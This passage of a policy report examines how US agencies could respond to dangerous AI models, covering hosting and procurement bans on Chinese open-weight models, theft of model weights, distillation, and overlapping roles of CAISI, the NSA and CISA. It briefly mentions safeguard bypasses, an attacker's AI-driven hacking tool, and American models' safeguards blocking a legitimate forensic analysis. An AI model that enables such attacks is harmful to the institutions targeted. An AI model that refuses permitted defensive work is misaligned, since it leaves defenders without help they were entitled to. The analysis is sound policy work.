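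**Hosting.** GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights take up about 320 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model at a useful speed takes several data-centre chips. That makes the model fairly expensive to run, which gives cloud companies some control. They could refuse to offer it as a ready-made service, and download sites could remove it. That would stop some casual misuse. A determined criminal could still rent general-purpose machines under a false name and load the files, and the cloud company would not normally know which model was running.

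**Procurement.** The government can decide what it buys. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, and to create an AI "bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The list matters because buyers often do not know which models a product contains. Senator Cotton's office published a letter saying that major defence contractors write military software with Cursor, a coding tool whose agent is built on Moonshot's Kimi. A ban would be hard to enforce until suppliers could trace such models, especially after someone has modified and renamed them.

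**Trade and import rules.** Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist, as a way to effectively cut off American access to Chinese models. I doubt it would block access to published weights, because the list mainly restricts what people may send to a company. Tom's Hardware notes that Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans could still download its GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 models.

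A ban on doing business with Chinese developers has a similar weakness, because companies can use Chinese models without doing business with the developers. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Customs law doesn't help either, because a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the US International Trade Commission's power to block unfair imports covers physical goods and not digital files.

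Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, in an article excerpted by Slashdot, that procurement bans are possible but a complete ban on open-source models is not. An American procurement ban would not have affected the attacker in this autumn's South Korean bank breaches, who used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model, according to the chairmen's report.

Restrictions also hinder defenders. Uren reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from July's break-in, finishing in hours what would normally take days. The safeguards on American models had blocked the work because the evidence contained real attack commands. A hosting ban without an American substitute would take that option away from the next victim. The chairmen partly accept this, since they also recommend building American open-weight models.

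### Stolen weights

No theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known, so the last column of the table is based on ordinary hacking cases and a few incidents that resemble weight theft. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA for public download about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating.

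The developer may not notice a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Prosecutors said Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, started uploading the company's secrets about AI chips and data centres to a personal account in May 2022. Google found out more than a year later. A spy agency might see stolen model weights in use abroad before the developer learns of the theft.

No public plan covers this case specifically, so Presidential Policy Directive 41 would apply, and the FBI would lead the investigation. The FBI also has the most useful compulsory powers in the first few days. It can require internet companies to preserve records before it has a warrant, and a judge can then let it search accounts and seize servers in the United States. Many countries keep officers on call to preserve evidence for one another under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, but China is not a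 member.

The directive does not specify who should warn hospitals, banks and others that an unknown group has the stolen Mythos-level model and that no developer is monitoring its use. CISA could give that warning, but the FBI might want to keep the theft secret while it looks for the thief. The laboratory would probably prefer secrecy too, and California's reporting rule would not apply unless the theft led to death or injury.

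I would have CISA decide when to warn defenders, with a short limit on any delay the FBI requests. An investigation can recover evidence but probably not every copy, so defenders need the time more than investigators do.

After about a week, the remaining steps are mostly punishment. The Treasury can freeze the assets of foreign hackers who steal trade secrets, and prosecutors can bring charges under theft and espionage laws. Since BIS deleted its export control entry for model weights in November, prosecutors can no longer argue that sending stolen weights to China breaks a listed control.

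Distillation is the closest current parallel, although the copier never gets the weights. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that sanctions were "on the table" (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). In November the House chairmen were still asking the government to penalize the practice.

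### Missing powers

The cases show four powers or duties that nobody clearly has.

- **A domestic pause.** No law plainly lets an official stop an American company serving a dangerous model to Americans. The Fable 5 order did so only as a side effect.
- **Notice of dangerous internal models.** OpenAI had no clear federal duty to report the warnings that came before the Hugging Face break-in.
- **Notice of stolen weights.** California's duty to report a theft starts only after somebody is hurt.
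- **Urgent repairs outside government.** Once weights are public, defence depends on patching, but CISA's orders stop at civilian federal agencies.

Giving authorities a new power over models would not fill the last of these gaps, the one that matters most after a model is stolen or openly released.

### Overlapping jobs

CAISI and the NSA both test models for dangerous cyber capability. The executive order should have clarified their roles, but Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) points out that it does not mention CAISI. According to CNN, the White House also told CAISI to delete its May announcement of new testing agreements and stay out of meetings with other agencies. A developer that found a bypass that month could reasonably have been unsure which of the two to call.

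Two testers can be useful if they check each other's work. In June, CAISI and the NSA both examined Anthropic's first repairs and both wanted further repairs. But it wastes effort to make a developer explain the same problem several times. After a theft, a California laboratory might get separate questions from the FBI, CISA and the Pentagon's new reporting system on the same day.

Repair work has a similar overlap, because the Treasury's Gold Eagle clearinghouse and CISA both handle reports of flaws. This overlap matters most after an open-weight release, when reports may arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them.

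### Powers unused or in conflict

In the spring, parts of the government took conflicting positions on Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and two months later the White House was writing guidance to let agencies use its new models despite that label, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Meanwhile, Bessent was urging banks to use Mythos. Each office may have had a good reason, but a company that hears all three messages has little idea what the government wants.

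The June order also had a timing problem, because four days after it took the American model Fable 5 offline, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was much weaker than Fable 5, so the order still kept a more dangerous tool out of reach. But nothing in the public record suggests that the officials who restricted Fable 5 had a plan for GLM-5.2.

The government has repeatedly prepared measures against Chinese models and dropped them. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four from 2025:

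- adding several laboratories to the Entity List;
- a public advisory from the NSA and the National Cyber Director;
- an order making American companies liable for breaches of Chinese models they host;
- supply-chain rules against open-source models from China.

Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped all of them. The launch of Kimi K3 revived the debate this July, and the administration again held back after Silicon Valley objected, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. OpenAI and Anthropic had argued for restrictions, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta opposed them, and all six had money at stake.

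Dropping the stronger measures was probably sensible, since they would have hurt American users more than foreign attackers. Dropping the advisory is harder to excuse. It would have needed few resources and no new law, and it would have told companies what to check before they built a Chinese model into their products.

### One lead agency or several

The events of June are the strongest argument for a single lead. Amazon reported its finding to the White House and then the Treasury, neither of which could test the finding or restrict the model. If there had been one known contact, the developer, the testers and the Commerce Department could have had the same facts that evening. A single lead would also be responsible for telling allies, which nobody seems to have done before the order.

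However, Congress has divided the powers among several agencies, so a lead agency for all four cases would still need Commerce to send a letter, the FBI to get a warrant and CISA to give orders to civilian agencies. Sending everything through the lead agency first could delay the one that was ready to act. The lead agency might also be the wrong one for half the cases, since a stolen file calls for investigators and a safeguard bypass calls for engineers.

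A single point of contact with a duty to pass on reports within an hour would provide most of the benefit, and each agency would keep its own powers. The Super Intelligence Force could set this up, as it includes Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*) and is already designing a reporting system. But a task force of senior officials is a poor choice to run the contact point, because that job needs trained staff on duty at night.

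### Security service or civilian body

*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, reported that before the executive order the administration was sharply split over giving intelligence agencies a larger part in evaluating models.

The NSA can compare a model with secret attack tools that CAISI may never see. It would also be well placed to recognise a stolen model in use abroad. But some of CNN's sources thought only CAISI had the right staff, and expected the NSA's rules on sensitive information to complicate the work. Much of the industry wanted to keep dealing with CAISI. A civilian body such as CAISI can also share its findings more easily with a hospital or an ally outside the Five Eyes.

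Neither civilian candidate, CAISI or CISA, is secure at present. CAISI's director took over after his predecessor was reportedly pushed out within four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CISA has had no Senate-confirmed head since President Trump returned to office, and the Brennan Center reports that the White House's latest budget would cut it by another $700 million.

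For a bypass or an internal model, I would have CAISI receive the report and run the first tests, and the NSA add classified evidence. The developer needs to see and answer most of the findings, which is easier with a civilian agency. The NSA should take the larger role when a foreign government may have the weights, because the urgent questions are then who has them and what they plan to do.

### Secret or public criteria

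Secrecy makes the test harder to game and keeps attackers from learning which skills worry the government most. It also lets officials change the threshold quickly as models improve.

With public criteria, developers would know when to report, and a court or Congress could check whether officials had treated two companies alike. The Federation of American Scientists suggests keeping the benchmark classified while NIST publishes the qualifications for trusted partners, based on the work an organisation does. A small water company's software supplier could then see whether it qualified, which it cannot do now.

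The same division would work for the order of response. The government could publish whom to call, which official can restrict a model, how soon the developer must be shown the evidence and when a restriction ends, because none of that would help an attacker write an exploit.
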